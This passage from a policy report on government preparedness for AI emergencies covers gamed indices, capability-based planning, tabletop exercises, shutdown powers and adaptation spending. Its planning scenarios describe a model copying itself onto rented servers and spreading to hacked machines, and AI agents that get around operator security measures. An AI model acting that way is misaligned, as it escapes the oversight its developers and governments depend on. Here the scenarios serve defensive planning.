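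Researchers also risk checking only unwelcome results. *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), a post about the island study, advises researchers to look for errors in the data or analysis when a result contradicts well-founded expectations. That is good advice, and here it uncovered real errors. But researchers who stop looking once they get the answer they expected will tend to confirm what they already believed. They can guard against this by publishing their method before they see the outcome data.

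### Gaming

An index can also lose its value because people respond to it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries (190 in its last edition) by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. For each country, lawyers and other specialists estimated the steps, time and cost of tasks such as registering a standard imaginary firm. Investors and politicians followed the ranks closely. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

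India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The World Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so officials could raise the national rank by concentrating on those two cities and the procedures the bank measured. Many of the improvements there may have been real, but a firm in a smaller Indian city could learn little about its own permits from the new rank.

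The publisher came under pressure as well. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition. WilmerHale, a law firm that the World Bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that staff had altered some of China's data under pressure from the bank's leadership, while the bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Without the changes, China would have ranked 85th. The bank had also found irregularities in the 2020 data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It abandoned the report in September 2021.

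An index of resilience to AI would create similar temptations. A country can lower its rate of reported cyber incidents by investigating fewer of them, and a ministry can raise the share of public bodies that meet a security standard by weakening the standard. Regions would also have a financial reason to look weak if a treasury funded those with the lowest scores, or to look strong if it rewarded high scores.

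The most useful protection is to measure performance directly and without much warning. An inspector could pick a hospital at random and ask its staff to restore one system from backup that day. The hospital could still prepare for the test, but only by making its backups work. The inspector should also report to someone other than the ministry being scored.

### Checks a planner can run

The easiest check is to rebuild the index in other ways and see whether the ranking changes. In the hospital example, a planner could draw thousands of random sets of weights. Region A would rank above region B in about 61% of them using the arithmetic mean, but in only about a third using the geometric mean. The order of the two regions therefore depends mostly on the method. Region A's backup score is the weakest in every version, so it is a much safer basis for spending than the ranking. The planner should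 also remove one indicator at a time, because a ranking that depends on a single old survey is weak evidence.

Next, the planner can compare the scores with the outcomes of past incidents. The scores must date from before the incident, since officials often improve their systems or paperwork after an attack. For a ransomware attack, suitable outcomes include the hours before staff detected it, the number of systems affected and the days until normal service resumed. The comparison should include organisations that avoided serious harm, because otherwise the planner can't tell whether the victims were unusually weak.

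A small number of incidents limits what this can show. With ten incidents, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A relationship as strong as the one Ledesma and colleagues found across 183 countries (−0.39) would usually not reach that threshold. Exercises can supply more cases. A ministry could write down which of 30 hospitals it expects to recover fastest, then run the same simulated attack in all of them. Exercises are easier than real attacks, particularly when staff know the date, so good results are weaker evidence than bad ones.

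Planners should publish a report on missing data alongside the scores. Suppose a region scores 0.8 on two capacities and has no figure for the third. Its average is 0.8 if the planner leaves out the missing score and 0.53 if the planner counts it as zero. Neither is clearly right, so the report should give the full range, which is 0.53 to 0.87 if the missing score could be anything from 0 to 1. It should also give the age of each figure and mark the estimates.

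Gaps in the data are rarely random. Jang and colleagues started with death records from 127 countries, but only 63 had complete monthly figures, and four of those dropped out when the records were matched with the index. The remaining 59 were mostly richer countries, so the study provides little evidence about the places where preparedness may be weakest. A national index could have the same gap if small hospitals without security staff never returned the questionnaire.

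Finally, governments should publish the component scores without an overall rank, which can hide a weakness, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in the AI readiness index. The United States ranked first overall in the 2019 Global Health Security Index but 19th for its risk environment, the category that later had the strongest relationship with mortality. The World Bank took a similar lesson from *Doing Business* and replaced it with *Business Ready*, which has no overall ranking. *Business Ready* surveys firms as well as experts and gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice.

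Leaving out the rank has a drawback, because ranks attract attention from ministers and newspapers. Journalists can also calculate their own ranks from the published scores. A government that wants a headline could instead report how many hospitals fall below a fixed minimum on any essential capacity. If 40 hospitals can't restore patient records within three days, a minister can ask for the list and find out how much it would cost to fix the problem.

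## Working out what government must be able to do in a crisis

A hospital that can't restore its patient records needs better backups. But if an AI agent attacked 40 such hospitals in one night, the government would also have to find out where the agent was running, get the company hosting it to switch it off, and tell patients which emergency departments were still open. Hospital scores don't measure whether the government could do any of this.

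Capability-based planning is a way to list these jobs in advance. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios and ask what the state would have to do in each. They then look for response capabilities that would be useful in many scenarios or essential in the worst ones. Unlike officials who rank risks by likelihood and impact, they don't have to agree on which scenario is most likely.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented servers. Experts may disagree widely about how likely this is, but officials can already ask who would notice it, which agency would take charge and which law would let that agency cut off the servers.

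### The American precedent

Defence planners were already using the method when the US Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List in 2007. The department derived the list from 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the list towards terrorist threats.

If planners favour the capabilities that the most scenarios call for, one that helps only against terrorism can score up to 12 out of 15, while one that helps only in the other emergencies can score at most 3, however often those emergencies happen. Planners who refuse to estimate probabilities can therefore bring them in through their choice of scenarios.

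The list also became outdated, because scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape it long after the threats had changed. The American record shows that a large government can plan this way, but this does not establish that the planning led to better responses.

### How the AI pilot works

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI in the summer of 2026. They chose four classes of severe threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

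To keep the set of scenarios balanced, they chose three questions with two possible answers each for every class, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers.

| Threat class | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do a few actors have the AI, or many? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use AI in this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
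| Biological attacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use AI in this way? Do a few actors have the AI, or many? |
| Cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do a few actors have the AI, or many? Does the AI act without human approval? |

For cyberattacks, one combination is a deliberate attack using a widely available AI that acts without human approval, such as criminals using a free AI agent to attack hospitals. Another is an accident involving a restricted-access AI whose actions a person approves, such as a security company's agent damaging a customer's network after an employee accepts its plan.

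When several scenarios fitted a combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the most severe one. Eight combinations in each of four classes would make 32 scenarios, but the library holds 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

Mengesha and colleagues list 65 response capabilities, each defined as a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that is already in use. This format makes the capabilities concrete enough to check. An official can check whether the government can order a data centre to shut down a model, but "respond to dangerous AI" is too vague to check.

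For each combination of capability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could realistically take its place?

Mengesha and colleagues also score each measure from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on externalities, meaning the harm the measure itself does. Effectiveness runs from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities run from money and effort alone to damage that lasts for years or hits people who were at little risk. They keep the two scores separate because a measure can be both very effective and very damaging.

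A "no" for "deployable" doesn't count against a capability. It means that the government has to build the capability before the crisis.

### Scoring one capability

Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented servers and is disrupting services in one country. To contain its deployment, the government must be able to order cloud companies to switch off the servers running the copies. The details and ratings in this example are illustrative and do not come from the pilot.

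Raters first divide the scenario into points in time. They look for the earliest point at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target:

- On day 1, the developer discovers that a copy has escaped, but nobody knows where it is, so an order could not reach it.
- On day 3, a cloud company finds copies on its servers and tells the government. All the conditions now hold, so raters score the capability here.
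- On day 6, the copies are still on the same servers.
- On day 10, the copies have spread to hacked computers abroad, and an order would achieve much less.

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes | The copies are running and could spread |
| Effectiveness | 3 | Switching off the servers would stop nearly all of them |
| Necessary | Yes | Nothing else would stop them in time |
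| Externalities | 2 | Other customers would lose services for several days |
| Deployable | No | Without a legal power and a list of contacts, the order would take more than a week |

Raters judge whether a measure is "deployable" at the last point before it becomes less effective or more harmful, which is day 6. This gives an unprepared government as much time as possible, but the measure is still not deployable.

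The ratings then go through five decision rules, each of which represents a strategy that a government might adopt.

| Rule | The capability passes if | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable, with effectiveness of at least 2 and externalities of at most 2 | Pass |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness is 3 and externalities are at most 2 | Pass |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and externalities are 1 | Fail |
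| Load-bearing | It is necessary and effectiveness is at least 2 | Pass |
| Worst case | It passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence | Fail, because the crisis is national |

A capability's score under each rule is the share of all scenarios in which it passes. One disputed rating can change several results. If a second rater pointed out that the shutdown would cut off distant hospitals that the model didn't threaten, the capability's externalities rating would rise to 3, and it would also fail the no-regret and decisive-only rules. It would still pass the load-bearing rule, which ignores side effects, so a government that used only that rule could end up with powers it would be afraid to use.

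### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They present the results as a demonstration of the method and say that the ranking is tentative.

Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked highest under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model passed in 32%, or one scenario and nine if the library has 28. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but rarely resolves a crisis by itself.

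Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. The hardest of them required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had all 12, and each had a 90% chance of working independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. If all 12 are necessary, a government that built only six would gain very little protection against that scenario.

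Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%). The difference is plausible, since most governments already have health agencies and cyber response teams, but few have anyone whose job is to stop a model that escapes human control.

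Mengesha and colleagues also looked for capabilities that only existential scenarios required. They found four, all forms of containment: cutting off computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure. But some cyber scenarios also required containment, and the team had not yet rated their severity. Containment may therefore be useful in much less extreme emergencies.

### Which findings could change

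Adding raters could easily change the percentages. Because 4% is a single scenario, one changed rating could double it. The figure of 12 out of 13 depends on yes-or-no judgements about substitutes, and a network engineer, for example, might know another way to isolate a server. It is also the highest figure for any scenario, so it does not describe a typical loss-of-control scenario. But some of the 52 unrated capabilities may also be necessary, which would raise the count.

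Coordination would probably stay near the top, partly because raters assume that the capabilities a measure depends on are missing and that the capabilities it hands over to are in place. Coordination hands over to almost everything else, so it may get credit for shutdown orders and vaccine deliveries that would fail in practice. The five rules also share many of the same conditions, so their agreement is weaker evidence. New raters using the same instructions would reproduce both effects.

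Adding more raters would not correct a bias in the scenarios either. Every scenario counts equally, so the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights, as it did in the American library. Mengesha and colleagues checked their scenarios against the UK Government Office for Science's five possible worlds for 2030, published in June 2026. All the scenarios fitted at least two of these worlds, but only 14% fitted "Slow Burn". Officials who expect slow progress would therefore have good reason to want a different library.

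Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would be a lot of work, because three raters answering five questions about each of the 1,820 combinations would give up to 27,300 answers. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using language models as raters, but say that someone must first validate them against human experts. A government could start with the coordination and containment capabilities and ask people who have managed emergencies or run data centres to rate them.

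Even a complete matrix would give an order of priority but not a budget. It also assumes a generic competent government, so each country would have to find out separately which capabilities it already has.

### What the UK assesses and plans

Britain already carries out such a check for other emergencies. The National Capabilities Assessment is an internal review of how well the government could respond to the reasonable worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. For the first time, a dedicated team also red-teamed the assessment, looking for flaws. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings" but does not describe them, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities were weak.

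A parallel assessment of local responders began with a pilot in September 2024 and has since covered their ability to handle cyberattacks, telecoms failures, water shortages and excess deaths, among other things. These capabilities would be useful whether or not AI caused the emergency, but none of the local capabilities the Cabinet Office names involves stopping an AI system.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the national assessment as Britain's only current way to prepare for acute AI emergencies, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. But officials test the 23 capabilities against worst cases they have already accepted. If loss of control is not among them, officials could judge every capability adequate without asking how to shut down a model. Adding even two or three AI scenarios to those worst cases would fix this.

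In October, the minister for AI told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the government was developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the culture department are working on them. Narayan said that officials would need to find the cause of an incident fast, limit the danger and help anyone it had harmed. He also promised a specialist team or similar "capability" for major incidents.

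The October statement names the bodies involved, which is a real change from March. When Narayan was asked then how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, he pointed to research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for work on alignment, but named no coordinating mechanism, according to the UK Parliament's record of his answer. The October statement still leaves open which body would lead and what legal powers the bodies would use.

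American agencies have so far concentrated on what companies should do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". It advises companies to build ways to stop an agent quickly, score the severity of incidents, run drills, and verify that containment works before they restart the agent. It also advises them to notify the government, which then needs people who can act on the information.

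### What a response plan has to settle

Governments have begun to rehearse such emergencies. The first American federal exercise with AI companies took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024, but the organisers did not disclose the scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Findings from two later sets of exercises have been published.

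*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025. Players took the roles of senior US security officials. They learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

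*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals exploited "FlowGPT", a fictional model that the government had funded. A rival open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards then appeared.

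#### Detection

A government first has to notice that it has an AI emergency. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) observe in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* that a major cyberattack is hard to tell from a routine one in its early stages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned on 30 November 2026 that automated attack tools let intruders work faster and hit more organisations but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they target (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). An AI-driven attack on 40 hospitals might therefore look like an ordinary break-in at each one, and only someone who compared the hospitals' reports would see the pattern.

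Loss of control is harder still to recognise, because experts do not agree on what it is. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others cover only far more advanced systems. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. Such uncertainty can delay a response, as it did in the European exercises, where players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis.

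NIST, NSA and CISA now offer a workable definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's rules or security measures. The agencies also define near-misses, which a government could learn from before anyone was hurt.

Officials then have to work out who or what is behind the attack. In the American exercises, the answer determined almost everything else. Players who blamed China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, while those who blamed a rogue AI wanted China's help to lock down networks. It would be very hard to do both, but players found some measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

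#### Ownership

A plan has to specify who is in charge and when that changes. In the American scenario, a suspected foreign attack turned into an AI emergency within a week. If the defence ministry had led at first, it would have needed a way to hand over to people who understood the model.

An incident can also go to the wrong team because of how it is labelled. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026), two officials at NIST, the US standards agency, propose separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm that AI systems cause. If a hacker hijacked an AI agent and used it to damage a power station, the incident would fit both descriptions. The October guidance would not treat it primarily as a control incident, because the hacker instructed the agent. Responders may not know about the hacker for days, so the same team should probably handle both kinds of case at the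 start.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking the government's contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators in advance. Both steps require few resources. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks of contacts during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, when they already needed them. Writing the plan can itself create some of these contacts. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* states that the planning process is as important as the document, because it helps participants understand what each of them is able and allowed to do.

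#### Legal powers and the means to use them

In all four American exercises, players wanted to shut down infected systems but found that the government was poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own most of these systems, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into machines, because an attacker could disable a software switch. Others worried about security and civil rights.

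It is also unclear whether governments have the legal power to order one customer's program in a private data centre switched off. An annex to the American *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* lists laws that support a federal response, including section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the president emergency powers over communications, and the Defense Production Act of 1950. Neither was written with AI in mind, so lawyers should work out before a crisis whether they would cover such an order. In Britain, ministers could settle the equivalent question in the coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the national framework for crisis response.

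CISA (2025) argues in a draft update of the American plan that no step-by-step manual could cover every cyber incident, and offers a flexible structure instead. This is reasonable for the response as a whole, but a shutdown order needs more detail, because a cloud company has to know in advance whose order to obey.

Even when a government's powers are clear, it may have nothing to use them on. In the European exercises, ministers could put pressure on the company behind FlowGPT, but they lost that leverage when the open-weight rival appeared. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. For the impossible cases, it favours investing immediately in resilience to limit what the AI can attack.

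Resilience also makes a shutdown easier to order. A minister can more readily switch off a cloud provider if the hospitals that use it can run on paper for a week. If the hospitals would have to close, the minister may hesitate until the model has spread.

#### Communication

Officials may have to coordinate the response without their usual phones and email. In one American exercise, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a separate, secure system. Players in all four exercises also wanted diplomats to have set up a channel to Beijing before the crisis.

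Information from the developer is just as important. The European players had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account, although the developer had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

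The exercises give less guidance on what to tell the public. European players thought specific, practical advice for the people most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence. The American players disagreed about whether civilians should help. Some would have encouraged people to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

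### How much weight the exercises can bear

These exercises are more useful for identifying questions than for answering them. The American ones lasted two hours each and, according to the report, had 50 participants: 33 analysts from RAND or other organisations and only 17 current or former officials. The designers also chose a scenario in which AI agents ran out of control, so it isn't surprising that players asked for ways to fight them.

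The two sets of exercises involved different countries, players and scenarios, but participants in both wanted better technical analysis available to government, a clearer picture of which infrastructure was vulnerable, and faster ways to work with other countries. RAND designed both sets using the same basic format, which may explain some of the agreement.

Britain went much further with its pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, which ran over three core days and involved central departments, the devolved governments, local responders, businesses and charities. The Cabinet Office used early findings from the exercise in a new pandemic strategy, published in March 2026.

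Neither set of AI exercises tested whether a shutdown order would work. A government could test this fairly cheaply by placing a harmless program on rented servers and timing how long officials take to find it and have it switched off. It could also test whether a capability would change what ministers decide. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning their scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly, which would show whether faster attribution leads to better choices or only more confident ones.

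## What adaptation spending can buy

A shutdown order helps only once an AI system is doing damage. Governments can also pay for measures that make attacks harder to start, block them, or help people recover from them. Bernardi and colleagues sort these measures by where they interrupt the chain from the use of AI to its final impact.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Suppose criminals use an AI model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping that someone will reveal a password. Sending the emails is the use, the break-in is the initial harm, and the impact comes when a hostile state buys the stolen designs. The manufacturer can act before each step:

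- **Avoid the harmful use.** The company keeps staff names and email addresses off its website, which leaves the criminals with fewer people to write to.
- **Defend against the initial harm.** It trains staff to recognise such emails and gives very few people access to the designs.
- **Remedy the effects.** It stores false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought.

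Bernardi and colleagues also count criminal penalties as avoidance. A prison sentence comes after the attack, but fear of it is supposed to deter people from trying. The table gives some of their examples for three other threats.

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | International agreements to prosecute attackers | AI tools that find and patch flaws | Backup power; rapid repair plans |
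| Faked media in an election | Criminal penalties; checks that accounts belong to real people | Public awareness campaigns; detection tools | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
| Too much reliance on AI decisions | Limits on automation where the stakes are high | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing the AI system from its role |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. The classification is most useful for spotting a one-sided plan. If avoidance stopped half of all attacks, defences stopped 80% of the rest, and remedies halved the damage from those that got through, the country would suffer 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, of the original harm. This assumes the layers fail independently, but an intruder in a hospital network might disable the alarms and the backups together.

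### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. A government identifies and assesses a risk, finds and evaluates possible responses, then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. The results feed into the next assessment. Britain's recent work on flaws in government software is a good example, although officials did not describe it this way.

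1. **Assess the risk.** The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models were quickly getting better at cyber tasks. But artificial tests could not show whether the models would find flaws in real government systems.
2. **Compare responses.** The government could have hidden its code from attackers. It publishes most new code by default, however, and Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* credits this openness with reducing duplication and making code easier to maintain. Prosecution is little help against criminals in countries that won't extradite them. Finding the flaws first would leave the benefits of open code intact.
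3. **Act and measure.** Officials ran a month-long pilot, counted what they found, and planned a second round with more departments and with code that is not public.

The third step is the easiest to do badly because the number of flaws found measures how much people searched, not whether departments became harder to attack. To measure that, officials could ask an independent team to search the same code six months later and count the serious flaws that remain.

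### Finding flaws before attackers do

In the first British pilot, teams from nine government organisations met every week to search public code with leading AI models. One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding because it found that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then verified the results.

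The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding. This excludes staff time, which probably cost much more. One flaw, which affected an important digital service, let an outsider run instructions on the government's own machine by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change.

Narayan told Parliament in October that, across both pilots, the teams had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. Not all of these left systems exposed, because other safeguards already covered some of the flaws in the first pilot. The government has not published a breakdown by severity or department (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*), but it says it has fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

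The programme will now receive another £24 million. Funding it is one of the better-supported purchases a government can make, since it produced fixes within weeks, but there is not yet evidence that attacks on government have become less successful. In late November, officials took some systems at the Department for Work and Pensions offline after a cyberattack that may have involved AI. Outsiders don't know whether the pilots had covered those systems, so they can't count the attack as evidence for or against the programme.

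The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also warns that finding a flaw does not fix it. Agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and confirmed flaws then joined the normal queue for repairs. A department that paid only for more searching would mainly add to the backlog of unchecked findings and unrepaired flaws.

### The PHP flaws as a test of patching speed

PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. In October 2026 its maintainers had to fix two flaws that let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the code because nobody knew how to exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). AI helped turn them into working attacks.

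The events ran as follows:

- **Early August:** Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that gave it control of PHP servers. A small group began a secret repair that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, as Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recounts.
- **17 October:** Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, four days before a fix was available.
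- **20 October:** Details leaked online. Calif also published a video of its working attack by mistake.
- **21 October:** The PHP team released the fixes. Mass activity by attackers began soon afterwards, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports.

The repair took about ten weeks, but operators had almost no warning before they had to install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many of them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked.

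Operators who already knew what software their servers ran moved much faster. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours with a ready-made list of which servers ran which version, and software that could update them automatically. The post promotes the tool that kept the list, so it is not a neutral source, but its explanation fits what InfoQ saw elsewhere. Older software was harder to fix because the PHP team released full updates only for version 8.2 and later, and many servers ran older versions.

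The mass hacking that people feared mostly did not happen. Rapid patching may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people thought. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the reaction was an emergency response or "mass hysteria". A researcher took only about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait, which is some evidence that the danger was real. The best test would be to look at servers that stayed unpatched for weeks. If attackers left most of them alone, patching speed probably mattered less than it seemed.

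The cheapest measure for a government is to keep an up-to-date list of the software it uses. The list helps with any flaw, whoever finds it, and officials can start on it immediately. Replacing unsupported systems costs more and takes longer. Until they are replaced, a hospital may have to choose between running a vulnerable website and closing its online booking.

### Protecting a minimum viable state

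No government can patch everything in a day, so it has to choose which systems to protect most. Estonia, which suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007, has produced one of the clearest proposals for how to choose. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine based on the "minimum viable state", the functions that a country can't go without even for an hour. The paper comes from a working group of officials, companies and academics and is not law.

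The doctrine has three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable interruption | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Emergency lines, hospital systems, electricity control, core payments | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and rehearsed fallbacks |
| Essential services | The wider health system, taxes, benefits, transport | Hours to days | Legal security duties and published recovery targets |
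| Wider economy | Small firms, local back offices | Longer, within limits | Basic security standards |

For each function in the top tier, the government would record what it depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it if the supply stopped. Before the Synnovis attack, such a register would have shown that several London hospitals depended on one laboratory, and someone would have had to name an alternative. Raieste and colleagues also want the government to rehearse each alternative on a published schedule, because they don't count an untested one as a fallback.

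A list and a register would cost little and could be ready within months. Audits and duplicate systems would cost far more, which is why Raieste and colleagues want the law to cap the size of the top tier. Limiting it will be difficult because every agency has a reason to call its own work essential. Raieste and colleagues reserve the top tier for functions whose loss for minutes or hours would directly threaten something like life, public order or national trust. Even their examples include property registers, few of which would seem to meet that test.

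The case for the doctrine rests mostly on logic. Attackers can make many attempts with few resources, so a government that spreads its defences evenly will protect nothing well. Estonia has years of experience under attack, but the paper does not compare the results of this approach with those of an alternative.

### Making a biological attack harder and easier to survive

DNA screening is a form of avoidance because it stops some attackers from getting the materials they need. Bengio and colleagues pair it with checks on customers' identities. A screening requirement could take effect fairly quickly, because it adds a step to sales that suppliers already make. Its main weakness is that even if most suppliers screen their orders, an informed attacker will use one that doesn't, so a national rule helps much less if foreign suppliers can ignore it.

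There is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so a regulator can't calculate from past cases how many attacks screening would prevent. But it could measure whether suppliers follow the screening rule by placing decoy orders and counting how many they flag.

Disease surveillance gives officials more time to respond to an outbreak, whether it is natural or deliberate. If infections double every four days, a laboratory network that detects an outbreak 12 days sooner lets officials begin contact tracing with one-eighth as many cases. Such networks take years to build and need permanent staff. During the Covid-19 pandemic, better-prepared countries seem to have detected a larger share of infections, though that finding depended on modelled data.

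Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment let a government respond within days if it has bought the right things. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, and a vaccine usually protects against only one disease or a few related ones. Britain planned for influenza and then faced Covid-19, which is a reason to put protective equipment first, since a good mask works against many airborne diseases. Governments also have to replace stock as it expires, so a stockpile is a recurring cost. AI may eventually reduce the need to guess what to stock by speeding up the development of treatments, but a new drug would still have to pass trials and reach patients.

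### Keeping infrastructure running when AI fails

AI can also create a hazard without any attacker. *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the US think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes how AI is becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications. AI in turn needs electricity, water and telecoms, so a power cut could disable the AI system that engineers rely on to restore the power.

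Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies should build in safeguards now, because adding them later may be too expensive or impractical. They point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is a persuasive argument for acting early, but it doesn't show which safeguards work.

The obvious safeguard is a fallback that doesn't use AI. Suppose a water company needs 20 people to run its pumps by hand but keeps only five once AI runs them. Even if it keeps the manual controls, it will have too few people to operate them. To maintain the fallback, the company has to train other staff and practise regularly, which uses up part of what it saved by automating. Many companies would be tempted to skip the practice unless the law required it.

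Fallbacks also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Bengio and colleagues use this case to argue for planning across sectors. An exercise at a single water company would miss a similar problem if its reserve operators needed trains to get to work.

Small operators may lack the money and specialists for advanced cyber defences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* is meant to help those that provide life-saving services. It runs until 10 December 2026, after which the institute will publish tools and recommendations. The organisers expect many good solutions to have little to do with cybersecurity. For a small water company, a full storage tank and a hand-operated valve might protect residents better than another security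 program.

### Helping people recognise fakes

Media literacy programmes teach people how AI-generated content works and how to check where a picture or story came from. Governments can teach this in schools or run a campaign before an election, but lasting change across a population would probably take years. Results may also differ by language, education and local media, so a course that works in Finland may not work in India.

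Teaching people to doubt what they see also has a drawback. Bernardi and colleagues warn of the "liar's dividend", in which politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Courses therefore need to teach people to recognise reliable evidence as well as false evidence. Evaluators should test both skills, because a group that rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only fakes.

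Detection software works faster, but many of its warnings are wrong when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector classifies 95% of both fake and genuine videos correctly. It will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine videos, so about 84% of its warnings will be wrong. A platform could use such a tool to choose videos for human review, but should not delete everything it flags. Bengio and colleagues describe detection as still at an early stage and plans for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature.

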